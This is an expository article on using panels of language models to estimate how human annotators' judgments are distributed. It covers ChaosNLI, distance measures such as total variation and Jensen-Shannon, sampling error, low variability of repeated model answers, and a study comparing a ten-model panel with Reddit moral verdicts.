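# Panels of Language Models as Estimates of How Human Judgments Are Distributed

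## Human judgment as a distribution, and how to measure closeness to it

A panel of language models is a set of different models that answer the same question, together with a rule for combining their answers. Panels are usually used to get a better single answer. But people often disagree about questions such as whether a comment is toxic or whether one sentence follows from another, and some evaluators want to know how people's answers are divided without asking a hundred people each time. Instead of taking a majority vote, these evaluators use the share of models that give each answer as an estimate of the share of people who would give it.

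*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced the dataset ChaosNLI. In natural language inference, people judge whether a second sentence is definitely correct given the first (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction), or neither (neutral). In one ChaosNLI item, the first sentence describes a person gliding through the air at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the second is "the person is falling to safety with the parachute". Of 100 people, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. The older dataset that supplied the item had only five labels for it, three for entailment and two for neutral, so it listed entailment as the correct answer.

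In another item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the question is whether she is listening to music. Again, three of the first five annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral, and the official answer became "entailment". But when Nie and colleagues asked 100 people, 93 chose neutral. The official answers alone don't distinguish this item from the parachute item. A model that answers "neutral" loses a point on both, even though half the annotators agree with it on the parachute item and nearly all of them do on the headphones item.

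### Disagreement that does not go away

Some disagreement between annotators comes from carelessness, and a majority vote is a sensible way to correct it. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, separates such errors from human label variation, her term for plausible differences between annotators who are doing their best. These differences may arise because the item is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure, annotators hold different opinions, or more than one answer is correct.

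*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tests how much of the disagreement among raters is variation rather than error. If raters make only random slips around one true answer, their ratings should form a single hump, and any second hump should vanish when new people rate the item. Fifty raters judged each of about 500 sentence pairs, using a slider to indicate how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. Removing unreliable raters left 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each. For every pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set ten ratings aside, fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture of several to the rest, and compared how probable each made the held-out ratings. The mixture almost never did worse. Most pairs had one peak, but on 20% the mixture had a second hump with more than a fifth of the weight, and this second group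 of answers was reproducible.

Giving raters more context did not make them agree when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this in a follow-up, using single words, then sentences, then a full paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts are also more tiring to judge, which could explain some of the rise, and the evidence for separate humps grew only between words and sentences. Context may reduce disagreement more in other tasks. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) concerns how two stretches of text connect when no word such as "because" marks the link, and attributes 31% of the differing labels to inherent ambiguity. There, annotators saw only a sentence or two on either side and filled in the rest of the story differently.

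For ChaosNLI itself, *Distributed NLI* (2021) reports that a manual check found mostly real differences of opinion behind the splits, and few errors.

### Who wants the shares

Annotation projects now use models for much of their labelling. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, point out that many of these projects also need to know where human annotators would have disagreed, so that a person can review those cases. Survey researchers want to know what share of people would give each answer, because that distribution is the result of an opinion poll.

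Scoring a model against majority answers can penalise it for correctly predicting how human judgments are distributed. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) tests an oracle that outputs the exact share of people who gave each answer, for every item in one part of ChaosNLI. The oracle's expected calibration error, a standard measure of the gap between a model's confidence and how often it matches the majority answer, was 0.25, worse than an ordinary fine-tuned model's 0.14. The oracle always picks the majority answer, so its accuracy is 100%, but on an item that splits 60/40 its confidence is only 60%, and the difference adds to its calibration error.

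### Terms

The *human distribution*, h, is the share of people who give each possible answer to one item. For the parachute item it is (0.5, 0.5, 0), in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction. The *consensus level* is the share who give the most common answer, which is 0.5 for the parachute item and 0.93 for the headphones item. A *hard label* is a single chosen answer, such as "entailment", without probabilities. The *vote shares*, v, are the shares of a panel's answers that go to each option, before anyone applies a majority rule. *Distributional error* is the distance between v and h on the same item.

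The distribution h does not show why annotators split. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, note that a split can come from groups that are confident in different labels or from shared uncertainty. The ChaosNLI instructions told annotators who felt unsure to choose the best category anyway, so a 50/50 split could have either cause. High consensus can also mislead. For example, 82 of 100 people took "technological advancement" to entail advancement in electronics, although other kinds exist and the item permits both readings.

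A panel can be judged by how often it picks the right answer or by how closely its vote shares match the human shares, and success on one does not imply success on the other. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A panel with vote shares of (0.8, 0.2, 0) picks the majority answer. A panel with shares of (0.44, 0.46, 0.10) does not, but its shares are closer to h on all the usual distances. Nie and colleagues found a similar pattern among fine-tuned models from 2020, whose output probabilities they compared with human shares. On the two three-option parts of ChaosNLI, the small model DistilBERT had the lowest accuracy of the nine models tested but the best score on one of the two distance measures.

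### The distances, on one example

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, use h = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to show that a hard label loses information. A model that chooses the second option and a model that chooses the third are both counted as wrong, though they differ from people in different directions. If four models in an invented panel of five choose the first option and one chooses the second, then v = (0.8, 0.2, 0), and with the same h the differences v − h are +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1.

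The simplest measure is the *absolute difference in shares*. On a yes/no item, this is a single number, the gap between the panel's "yes" share and the human one. Ni and colleagues use it for hate speech and emotion labels, and it also suits the yes/no verdicts on everyday moral conflicts in the Moral Dilemma Dataset. With three options there are three gaps (0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and their sum, the Manhattan distance, is 0.4.

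*Total variation* is half that sum:

TV(v, h) = ½ Σ |vᵢ − hᵢ| = ½ (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the panel's shares and the human shares. A distance of 0.2 means that one fifth of the panel's votes would have to move to another option for the shares to match. Baan and colleagues favour this measure because it is symmetric, stays between 0 and 1, and remains defined when an option has no votes. On a yes/no item, it equals the absolute difference in "yes" shares. Some papers report the full sum, so their values need to be halved before comparison.

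*Squared error* adds up the squares of the gaps, which here gives 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06. One large gap therefore counts for more than several small gaps with the same total. Li and colleagues use squared error for panels, and *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) uses it under the name "Brier-soft".

*Kullback-Leibler divergence* comes from information theory and measures how badly v serves as a stand-in for h:

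KL(h‖v) = Σ hᵢ ln(hᵢ / vᵢ)

Here KL(h‖v) is infinite because one person in ten chose the third option and no model did, so the formula divides by zero. Small panels often leave options empty, so anyone who uses this measure on vote shares has to give the empty option some small share, and the result depends heavily on how small. With v = (0.79, 0.20, 0.01) the divergence is 0.19, and with v = (0.799, 0.200, 0.001) it is 0.41, although the panel is essentially the same. In the other direction, KL(v‖h) is finite, at 0.15, because people left no option empty.

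*Jensen-Shannon divergence* avoids the infinity by comparing both distributions with their midpoint m, which here is (0.7, 0.25, 0.05):

JS(h, v) = ½ KL(h‖m) + ½ KL(v‖m) = ½ (0.032 + 0.062) = 0.047

Nie and colleagues report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.22 in the example. These figures use natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms the distance is 0.26, so the base is another thing to check before comparing two papers.

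| Measure | Value for h = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), v = (0.8, 0.2, 0) |
|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences (Manhattan) | 0.40 |
| Total variation | 0.20 |
| Squared error | 0.06 |
| KL(h‖v) | infinite |
| KL(v‖h) | 0.15 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.047 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.22 |

The field has no agreed standard for measuring closeness. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) notes this and reports five measures side by side, two of which (Manhattan distance and total variation) differ only by a factor of two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a study of a nine-model panel, pairs total variation with a symmetric version of Kullback-Leibler. The 2025 competition on learning from disagreement described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) dropped cross-entropy, a close relative of Kullback-Leibler,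 after earlier work had shown that it behaves counterintuitively. The competition instead used Manhattan distance for unordered answers and Wasserstein distance for rating scales. Wasserstein distance weights each misplaced vote by how far it is from where it belongs. If a vote belongs at 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, placing it at 2 is a smaller error than placing it at 6, whereas total variation treats the two errors alike.

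Some studies compare only the amount of disagreement, for example by correlating the variance of model answers with the variance of human answers across items. This helps identify contested items, but it can't replace a measure of distance between the two distributions. Ni and colleagues point out that "yes" shares of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same variance, even though the majority answer is "no" in the first case and "yes" in the second.

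### How much of the gap is chance

In practice, h is a tally of one group's answers, although so far it has stood for the views of people in general. A different group would have produced a slightly different tally. Li and colleagues therefore treat h as an empirical target and do not claim that it is the exact distribution in the population. The usual model, which Baan and colleagues state explicitly, is that each annotator's answer to an item is an independent draw from one underlying distribution.

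With that model, we can calculate how far apart two samples from the same population would be on average. If the population splits evenly on a yes/no item, the "yes" share among 32 answers has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 32) ≈ 0.088. Variances add, so the difference between the shares in two independent samples of 32 has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.088 ≈ 0.125. This difference roughly follows a bell curve centred on zero, for which the average absolute value is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times the standard deviation. The two shares will therefore differ by about 0.10 on average. If only one side is random, because the panel's shares are fixed or the other sample is enormous, the average difference is 0.80 × 0.088, or about 0.07.

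A panel that shows an average absolute difference of 0.10 from 32 human answers on evenly split items may be doing very well. Adding items does not lower the floor set by chance, because absolute differences cannot cancel. Only collecting more answers per item lowers it, and the floor shrinks with the square root of their number. With 100 human answers and a fixed panel, it is still 0.04. The floor also depends on the consensus level, and is about 0.06 for an item that splits 90/10 with 32 answers on each side. A measured gap of 0.10 is therefore mostly chance on an evenly split item, but less so on a lopsided one.

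Squared error is easier to correct. Its expected value against a sample of n people is the error against the whole population plus (1 − Σhᵢ²)/n, and an evaluator can estimate the second term and subtract it. That term is also the expected error of n randomly chosen people used in place of a panel. In the worked example it is 0.54/n, so the panel's error of 0.06 equals the average error of nine people. Li and colleagues base their human-equivalent size on this comparison. Baan and colleagues had earlier made a similar comparison using total variation. They drew 20 of the 100 human answers per item and treated the resulting score as the best a classifier could realistically reach. Twenty random people would average about 0.1 on an item like the worked example, while the fine-tuned model that Baan and colleagues tested averaged 0.26 on its dataset.

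The number of answers needed per item depends on the measure. Kohli trained language-inference models on answers from 3 to 100 people per item. With about 10 people per item, the models achieved 87–95% of the possible improvement in Kullback-Leibler divergence, but they needed 20 to 50 to learn which items people disagree about. These counts are probably too low for measuring h on a single test item, because training averages out noise over thousands of items, which a single-item measurement cannot do.

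### ChaosNLI

Much of the evidence on panels and human distributions rests on ChaosNLI, because few datasets have so many answers per item. It has 100 answers for each of 4,645 items, in three parts. Two parts pose the three-way question from the parachute example. One has 1,514 items from SNLI, whose first sentences are image captions, and the other has 1,599 from MNLI, which draws on sources such as letters, fiction and telephone conversations. The third part, αNLI, has 1,532 items, each giving the beginning and end of a short story. Annotators choose which of two events more likely led from one to the other. Nie and colleagues screened annotators with a test and kept checking them against items on which nearly everyone agrees. They chose SNLI and MNLI items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed, so these two parts contain far more disagreement than ordinary text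 would. With 100 answers, the majority answer differed from the original one on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items.

Nie and colleagues then collected 100 more answers per item, from different people, for 200 items from each part. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the two groups was 0.04 on αNLI, 0.06 on SNLI and 0.07 on MNLI. A standard approximation for two samples of 100 from one population gives about 0.04 with two options and 0.06 with three, so the groups differed by roughly the amount expected by chance, which is good evidence that the shares are stable. The hard labels were less stable. On MNLI the two groups' majority answers matched on only 86% of items, so a panel that misses the official answer on one such item in seven may be doing no worse than another hundred people would.

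## Why one model's repeated answers are less varied than people's

The simplest way to get a distribution from a language model is to ask it the same question many times, in separate conversations, and count the answers. The model picks each word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so its answers can differ from run to run. If 100 runs on the parachute item gave 50 "entailment" and 50 "neutral", they would match the 100 people's answers exactly. In practice, the model often gives the same answer in nearly all the runs.

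In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models 258 experiments from cognitive science and compared the variation between runs with the variation between participants. GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, Gemma 4 14% and Claude Opus 10%. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) also found a large gap when answers were open-ended. Asked for the first word they associated with a cue word, people gave 38.4 different responses per cue on average, compared with 14.5 from a Mistral model, 6.8 from a Llama model and 1.4 from a Qwen model. Qwen's few responses were mostly ones that many people give, so it guessed typical answers well but missed most of the range.

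### Choosing who gets a kidney

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, studied choices between two patients who need the one available kidney and differ in age, alcohol consumption or number of dependants. The researchers took 14 scenarios from an earlier study of human participants and gave each model the full set 60 times. On average, 17.31% of people chose the less popular patient. Among eight models, the average share of a model's answers that differed from its own most common choice ranged from 0.24% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These percentages measure how much each model's answers vary, not how often they agree with people's.

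The models also gave firm answers to questions that divide people. In a second set of scenarios, Dickerson and colleagues compared 150 people with 30 runs of each model. When one patient was better on every attribute, more than 90% of people typically agreed, and the models chose the same patient. When the attributes conflicted and people split, most models sometimes settled on the patient most people had rejected. In a further experiment, two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of health or drinking habits, so repeated runs gave the same answer.

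When the researchers added a "flip a coin" option, people used it across most scenarios, but the models rarely did, even when the researchers reworded it as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information".

Near-unanimous answers were not always stable. When Dickerson and colleagues described the two patients in the opposite order, Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient changed in 5 of the 14 scenarios. Sixty identical answers may therefore reflect the order in which one prompt described the patients.

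### Asking for a 49% chance

A model's answers can vary too little even when it is told which shares to produce, so not knowing how people split is probably not the whole explanation. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, making 100 separate calls for each probability. With a target of 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in only two of the 100 calls. All eight models answered "0" nearly every time when the target was 49%, and "1" nearly every time when it was slightly above 50%.

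The switch overrode strong preferences for particular words. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" 98% of the time when the target was 50%, averaged over both orders of the two words. When the target for "sun" fell to 49%, it never chose "sun", even when "sun" was listed first.

The models did better when they gave several answers in one call, because later answers compensated for earlier ones. But the results were too regular. With a target of 15%, most models gave exactly one "1" in ten answers on nearly every run, whereas independent draws would give that result only 35% of the time.

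A model can therefore be given the right percentages in its prompt and still not reproduce them across separate calls. This is one reason some researchers ask models to state the percentages instead.

### Training that rewards the best answer

Yang and Zhang attribute the less varied answers to training on questions with a single correct answer using reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. They did not test this by comparing models before and after such training, but simple arithmetic shows why reinforcement learning could make answers less varied, even when the score comes from human preferences.

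Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A, 40% prefer answer B, and the reward for an answer is the share of raters who prefer it. A model that answers A with probability q has an expected reward of

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The expected reward is highest, at 0.6, when the model always answers A (q = 1). Matching the raters with q = 0.6 gives only 0.52. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which weakens the pressure to always answer A but doesn't remove it.

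Ni and colleagues come closest to testing the role of training. They compared models trained on verifiable answers with models built on the same base but trained on human feedback. On items where at least a third of annotators held the minority view, the models trained on verifiable answers came closer to the actual split among annotators in only 9 of 50 settings. Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1, trained on verifiable answers, and DeepSeek-V3, trained on human feedback, gave very different estimates. R1 mostly treated the annotation guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while V3 gave more weight to annotators' different backgrounds.

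This is only indirect evidence about repeated answers, because the models estimated what percentage of annotators would say yes. The models trained on verifiable answers also write longer reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

Further training can bring some variety back. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 human decisions about which patient should get a kidney, including some where the person chose to flip a coin. After training, the models often chose to flip a coin, which they had never done before. But in more than 60% of those cases, the person had chosen a patient.

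### Temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At temperature T, the software raises each candidate word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher values make them more even.

If a model gives one answer a 99% probability and another 1%, the odds are 99 to 1. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces the odds to √99, or about 10 to 1, so the first answer still has a 91% probability. A 60/40 split would require a temperature of about 11, but Gemini 2.5 Pro allows at most 2.

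No single temperature would suit every item either. If the model started at 99/1 on both the headphones item and the parachute item, a temperature of about 1.8 would match people's 93/7 split on the headphones item, but no finite temperature would give exactly 50/50 on the parachute item.

High temperatures also make nonsense more likely. Suppose 100,000 irrelevant words each have a probability of one in a billion at a temperature of 1. The chance of the model picking any of them is one in 10,000, but it rises to about 74% at a temperature of 2, unless the software excludes unlikely words. In the kidney study, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced gibberish at a temperature of 2.

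*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (Brousse and Radpour, 2026) reports on a model whose repeated answers had almost no spread for a higher temperature to amplify. People and Llama 3.3 70B rated a person's ability from 1 to 5 after reading a sentence with "even" or "only". For example, "Only Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike is unusually capable. The model answered each prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1 and gave every "only" sentence a 5, while people averaged 4.31. On a subset of sentences, the model's ratings changed very little between temperatures of 0 and 2.

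Other studies had mostly similar results. In the kidney study, eight models still gave usable answers at a temperature of 2. In 102 of the 112 combinations of model and scenario, all ten runs gave the same answer. If people split 83/17 on a scenario, ten of them would all agree only about one time in six. Yang and Zhang found the same switch at Gemini's maximum temperature. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) reports that higher temperatures changed the format and length of answers more than the scores in them. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), the spread of simulated survey answers barely changed across three temperatures.

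Temperature matters when a model gives substantial probability to more than one answer. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), raising it increased the variance of simulated survey answers and made them less often all the same, but also produced many more invalid answers. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that lowering the temperature made estimates of human survey answers less accurate with every prompting method tested. An evaluator who has to sample one model should therefore avoid very low temperatures, but can't expect high ones to make its answers as varied as people's.

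### Reasoning before the answer

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and once the reasoning favours one option, the answer is nearly certain. Repeated answers can still vary if the reasoning varies. If 60 of 100 reasoning texts favoured one patient and 40 the other, the answers would split 60/40. The spread disappears when the reasoning keeps leading to the same answer.

Yang and Zhang found this with a genetics problem. A fragment of genetic material fits two genes equally well, and earlier fragments matched gene A 1,000 times and gene B 1,500 times. To keep the totals accurate, a model should assign such fragments to A 40% of the time. All five models tested reached this conclusion in their reasoning but almost always answered B.

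In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how reasoning before answering affects models' survey answers. They used an unpublished 2010 survey in which 52 Koreans said, for each of 12 instant noodle promotions, whether they would buy any, which brand, and how many packs. Ten models received a profile of each respondent and answered five times per promotion, which gave 3,120 responses per model for each version of the prompt. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human answers rose from 0.264 when models answered directly to 0.286 when they first reasoned freely in writing, and to 0.290 when their written reasoning followed set instructions.

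Moon and colleagues suggest that reasoning commits a model to one justification and so narrows its answers. This is plausible, but they measured how far the models' answers were from people's and did not measure the narrowing itself. With reasoning, the correlation between human and model answers across promotions also fell from 0.76 to 0.69, so some of the extra distance may come from answers moving in the wrong direction. The "reasoning" was also unusual, because each model wrote background assumptions about the respondent before it saw any promotion. It was told not to name a brand or quantity, and the same text was then included in all 12 prompts.

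Ni and colleagues also found that reasoning can be associated with worse estimates of human disagreement, but in models trained on verifiable answers, and making those models reason for longer changed little. For models trained on human feedback, they found the opposite of Moon and colleagues' result, with written reasoning helping in 70% of settings on the high-disagreement items. The difference in tasks may explain this. Ni and colleagues told models to consider why annotators might disagree and asked for a percentage. Listing reasons on both sides can improve a percentage estimate, but a model that has to pick one brand can't express both sides in its answer.

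Ni and colleagues also counted ten repeated answers per item, which is closer to the noodle study's method. When the 70B model judged which chatbot reply was more helpful, its average absolute difference from the human share was 0.41 without reasoning, 0.36 with it, and 0.28 for the version trained on verifiable answers. But the prompt asked for the label that most annotators would choose, and the reasoning models also predicted that label better, which can reduce the difference without making the answers more varied. For the 8B models on hate speech, the difference grew, from 0.16 without reasoning to 0.21 with it and 0.23 for the version trained on verifiable answers.

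Two studies of simulated surveys found no clear effect from written reasoning. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) reports similar diversity with and without it, and *Survey Response Generation* (2025) found that it did not consistently bring answers closer to people's. The evidence that reasoning makes answers less varied is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they lack variety even without it.

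### One model is not a population

People differ in their values and experience, whereas repeated runs of one model, as Brousse and Radpour point out, only add noise to a single judgment. Comparing many runs with many people may therefore seem unfair, since nobody would expect one person, asked 60 times, to reproduce the views of a country.

Dickerson and colleagues reply that they are evaluating a deployed system, not treating the model as a population. Many users query that system repeatedly, so its answers have the reach of a population's. I think an evaluator who wants to estimate h can accept both the objection, which explains why repeated answers from one model are a poor estimate, and the reply, which explains why their narrowness still matters.

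### What this means for pooling

If each model nearly always gives one answer, most of the spread in a panel has to come from differences between its members. For a yes/no question, let pₘ be the share of member m's runs that say yes, and let p̄ be the average of these shares across members. The variance of a randomly chosen answer then has two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₘ(1 − pₘ) + variance of pₘ across members

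The average on the right is the variation within members, and it is close to zero when every member nearly always repeats itself.

In one kidney scenario, patient A has one dependant and one drink a day, and patient B has two of each. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B chose A in every run, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in 98% of runs. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B never chose A, and the other three models chose A in 10% to 20% of runs. The average across all nine is almost exactly 50%, and differences between models account for about 81% of the variance. Running each model more often would barely change the average, which could shift a lot if a few models were replaced.

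Pooling models adds no spread when they all give the same answer. Choosing between an 18-year-old and a 32-year-old patient who were otherwise identical, all nine models picked the younger one in every run at the default temperature, so the pooled shares are as one-sided as any single model's. Wu and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tend to match people poorly on the same experiments, and they doubt that switching model families alone would close the gap.

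## How answers are drawn from a pool of models, round by round

When each model nearly always repeats its own answer, a panel's vote shares depend heavily on how many answers each member supplies. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) took everyday moral conflicts from Reddit, each with verdicts from dozens of people. For every human verdict, they drew one from a pool of ten language models, which they call a council.

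### The procedure

In one of their dilemmas, a 15-year-old boy who has lost his mother questions his father insistently about plans to meet friends, and the father scolds him for being controlling. Suppose 32 people have said whether the boy behaved acceptably. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Count the human verdicts. There are 32, so the panel must also supply 32.
2. Ask each of the ten models once. The prompt requests a verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable", followed by a short explanation.
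3. Run further rounds, picking a model at random from the pool, until there are 32 answers.
4. Divide the number of "acceptable" answers by 32, and take the absolute difference from the human share.

Russo and colleagues tested single models in the same way, by asking one model as many times as there were human verdicts.

The paper describes the third step in one sentence, which can be read two ways. Each further round may add one answer from one random model, so that by chance some models answer five times and others only once. Or each round may go through the whole pool in random order and stop when there are enough answers, so that the number of answers per model differs by at most one. The paper also doesn't specify whether every model is equally likely to be chosen, or what happens when a model refuses to give a verdict.

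### Random draws and equal quotas

Let pₘ be the probability that model m answers "acceptable", and p̄ the average of these probabilities across the pool. If every model is equally likely to be drawn and none refuses, a randomly drawn answer is "acceptable" with probability p̄, so the expected share of "acceptable" votes is also p̄. This is true on both readings of the third step, but the readings differ in how far the vote share in one set of answers is likely to be from p̄.

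If all N answers are independent random draws, the variance of the vote share is

p̄(1 − p̄) / N

If every model instead supplies the same number of answers, the variance is

[p̄(1 − p̄) − variance of pₘ across models] / N

With random draws, chance determines both which models answer and what each one outputs. Equal quotas remove chance from the choice of models, so the formula no longer includes the variation between models. *Variance reduction*, a chapter of University of Arizona lecture notes on simulation, proves the same result for any population divided into groups and calls the method stratified sampling.

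Take an invented pool of ten models. On some dilemma, six always answer "acceptable", two never do, and two do so half the time. The average is p̄ = (6 + 0 + 1)/10 = 0.7, so a single random answer has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Differences between models account for 0.16 of this, and only 0.05 comes from the two models that vary. For 32 answers, the standard error of the vote share (the square root of its variance) depends on how the evaluator draws them:

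| How the 32 answers are drawn | Standard error |
|---|---|
| All at random | 0.081 |
| One from each model, then 22 at random | 0.071 |
| Three from each model, then one each from two random models | 0.043 |
| Exactly equal quotas (3.2 answers per model, so only a theoretical limit) | 0.040 |

The two middle rows correspond to the two interpretations of the third step. A single round, with one answer from each of the ten models, has a standard error of 0.071. This is lower than the standard error for 32 random draws, with less than a third as many answers.

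An evaluator who knew which models vary could do better still. *Variance reduction* shows that the best plan takes more answers from the more variable groups and then weights each group by its true size. In the example, the evaluator could take one answer from each of the eight predictable models and twelve from each of the other two, then average within each model before averaging across models. The standard error falls to 0.02, but the evaluator must first find out which models are predictable on which items.

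How much this matters depends on how close the panel's average, 0.7, is to the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable. If that share were also 0.7, random draws would still miss it by 0.06 on average, and equal quotas by 0.03. If people split evenly, either method would miss by about 0.20. Ten times as many answers would cut the standard errors to about 0.03 for random draws and 0.01 for equal quotas, but the panel would still miss by about 0.20, because more rounds only bring the vote share closer to 0.7.

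Real models seem to resemble the invented ones. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 posts from the subreddit that Russo and colleagues used. They ran each model three times at a temperature of 0.4. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict every time on 96.1% of posts. DeepSeek V3 was the least consistent of the four and did so on 86.6%. On average, two runs of the same model disagreed on roughly 5% to 6% of posts, while two different models disagreed on 29%. In a pool of these four, differences between models would make up about three quarters of the variance, so equal quotas would roughly halve the standard error.

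### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

The human verdicts come from r/AmItheAsshole, a subreddit where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from July to December 2024, with 684,360 direct replies. They kept only replies that blamed or cleared the poster and dropped the rarer verdicts that everyone was at fault, that no one was at fault, or that the post lacked information.

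Russo and colleagues didn't show the models the original posts, because models tend to side with whoever tells the story and may have memorised Reddit threads during training. Instead, GPT-4o-mini retold each post without the subreddit's typical language, then judged three times whether the new version still looked like a post from there. They kept the 7.2% of dilemmas that it never flagged as looking like one. The final dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 verdicts, an average of 32 per dilemma.

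The retelling seems to have reduced the models' bias towards the narrator. On the original posts, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between models and people was 0.12 where more than 90% of commenters backed the narrator, but over 0.35 where more than 90% opposed the narrator. After the retelling, the figures were 0.12 and 0.14.

### Results

Russo and colleagues report an average absolute difference from the human share of 0.22 for the panel, 0.25 for the three OpenAI models and 0.28 for the Claude models. The appendix gives a score for each model, at temperatures of 0 and 1:

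| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of ten models | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Personas, inferred profiles | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Personas, sampled age and gender | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 0.36 | 0.32 |
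| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The ten members average 0.29 at a temperature of 1, so the panel is 0.07 better than a typical member. It leads the OpenAI group, at 0.25, by 0.03, and o1, the best member, by only 0.01. Russo and colleagues found the panel's lead over every alternative statistically significant, but their chart of pairwise gaps shows its closest rival 0.03 behind, which doesn't match the table. An evaluator who already knew that o1 was the best member would have gained little by adding the other nine, but identifying the best member requires some human answers to check against.

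At a temperature of 0, the panel only tied with o1. Raising the temperature to 1 improved the panel by 0.07 and its members by 0.06 on average, so these models must have varied their answers on many of the dilemmas. That is a larger effect than most of the temperature studies found, though few of them started from 0. All ten models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of how a panel of current models would do.

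The two persona rows test whether a model matches human judgments more closely when it plays different people. In one version, each prompt gave the model an age and gender, sampled from what the subreddit's users say about themselves. In the other, Russo and colleagues inferred commenters' age, gender and political leaning from the other subreddits they post in, and gave these to the model as scores between −1 and +1. Neither version did as well as the three OpenAI models without personas. The paper gives one score per version and doesn't say which model or models played the personas, so it is hard to tell whether the personas helped those models.

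The errors were largest where people disagreed most. When at least 90% of people agreed, the models came close to the human shares. On dilemmas that split people almost evenly, the panel's average difference from the human shares was about 0.30, against 0.34 for the OpenAI models. Chance alone would produce a difference of only about 0.10. A difference of 0.30 means the panel typically voted something like 80/20 on these dilemmas. Even the best models often gave a single answer on them, which was usually "acceptable" according to the preprint, also titled *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025).

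Russo and colleagues later collected 300 more dilemmas to test Dynamic Moral Profiling, a prompting method meant to widen the range of a model's answers. The panel's average difference on these dilemmas was 0.24. Nothing in the panel had been fitted to the first set, so this amounts to a replication on new dilemmas from the same subreddit.

### What a constant guess would score

An average difference of 0.22 is hard to interpret without a simple baseline. One baseline is to ignore the dilemmas and always guess that half of people will say "acceptable". On an item with a consensus level of 0.8, this guess misses by 0.3. The appendix lists how many dilemmas fall into each band of consensus, which is enough to calculate the guess's average error if the dilemmas are spread evenly within each band. The last column of the table shows the opposite strategy, a model that gives the majority answer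 to every dilemma in all 32 runs.

| Consensus level | Dilemmas | Error of always guessing one half | Error of always giving the majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 324 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 324 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 324 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 323 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 323 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| All | 1,618 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

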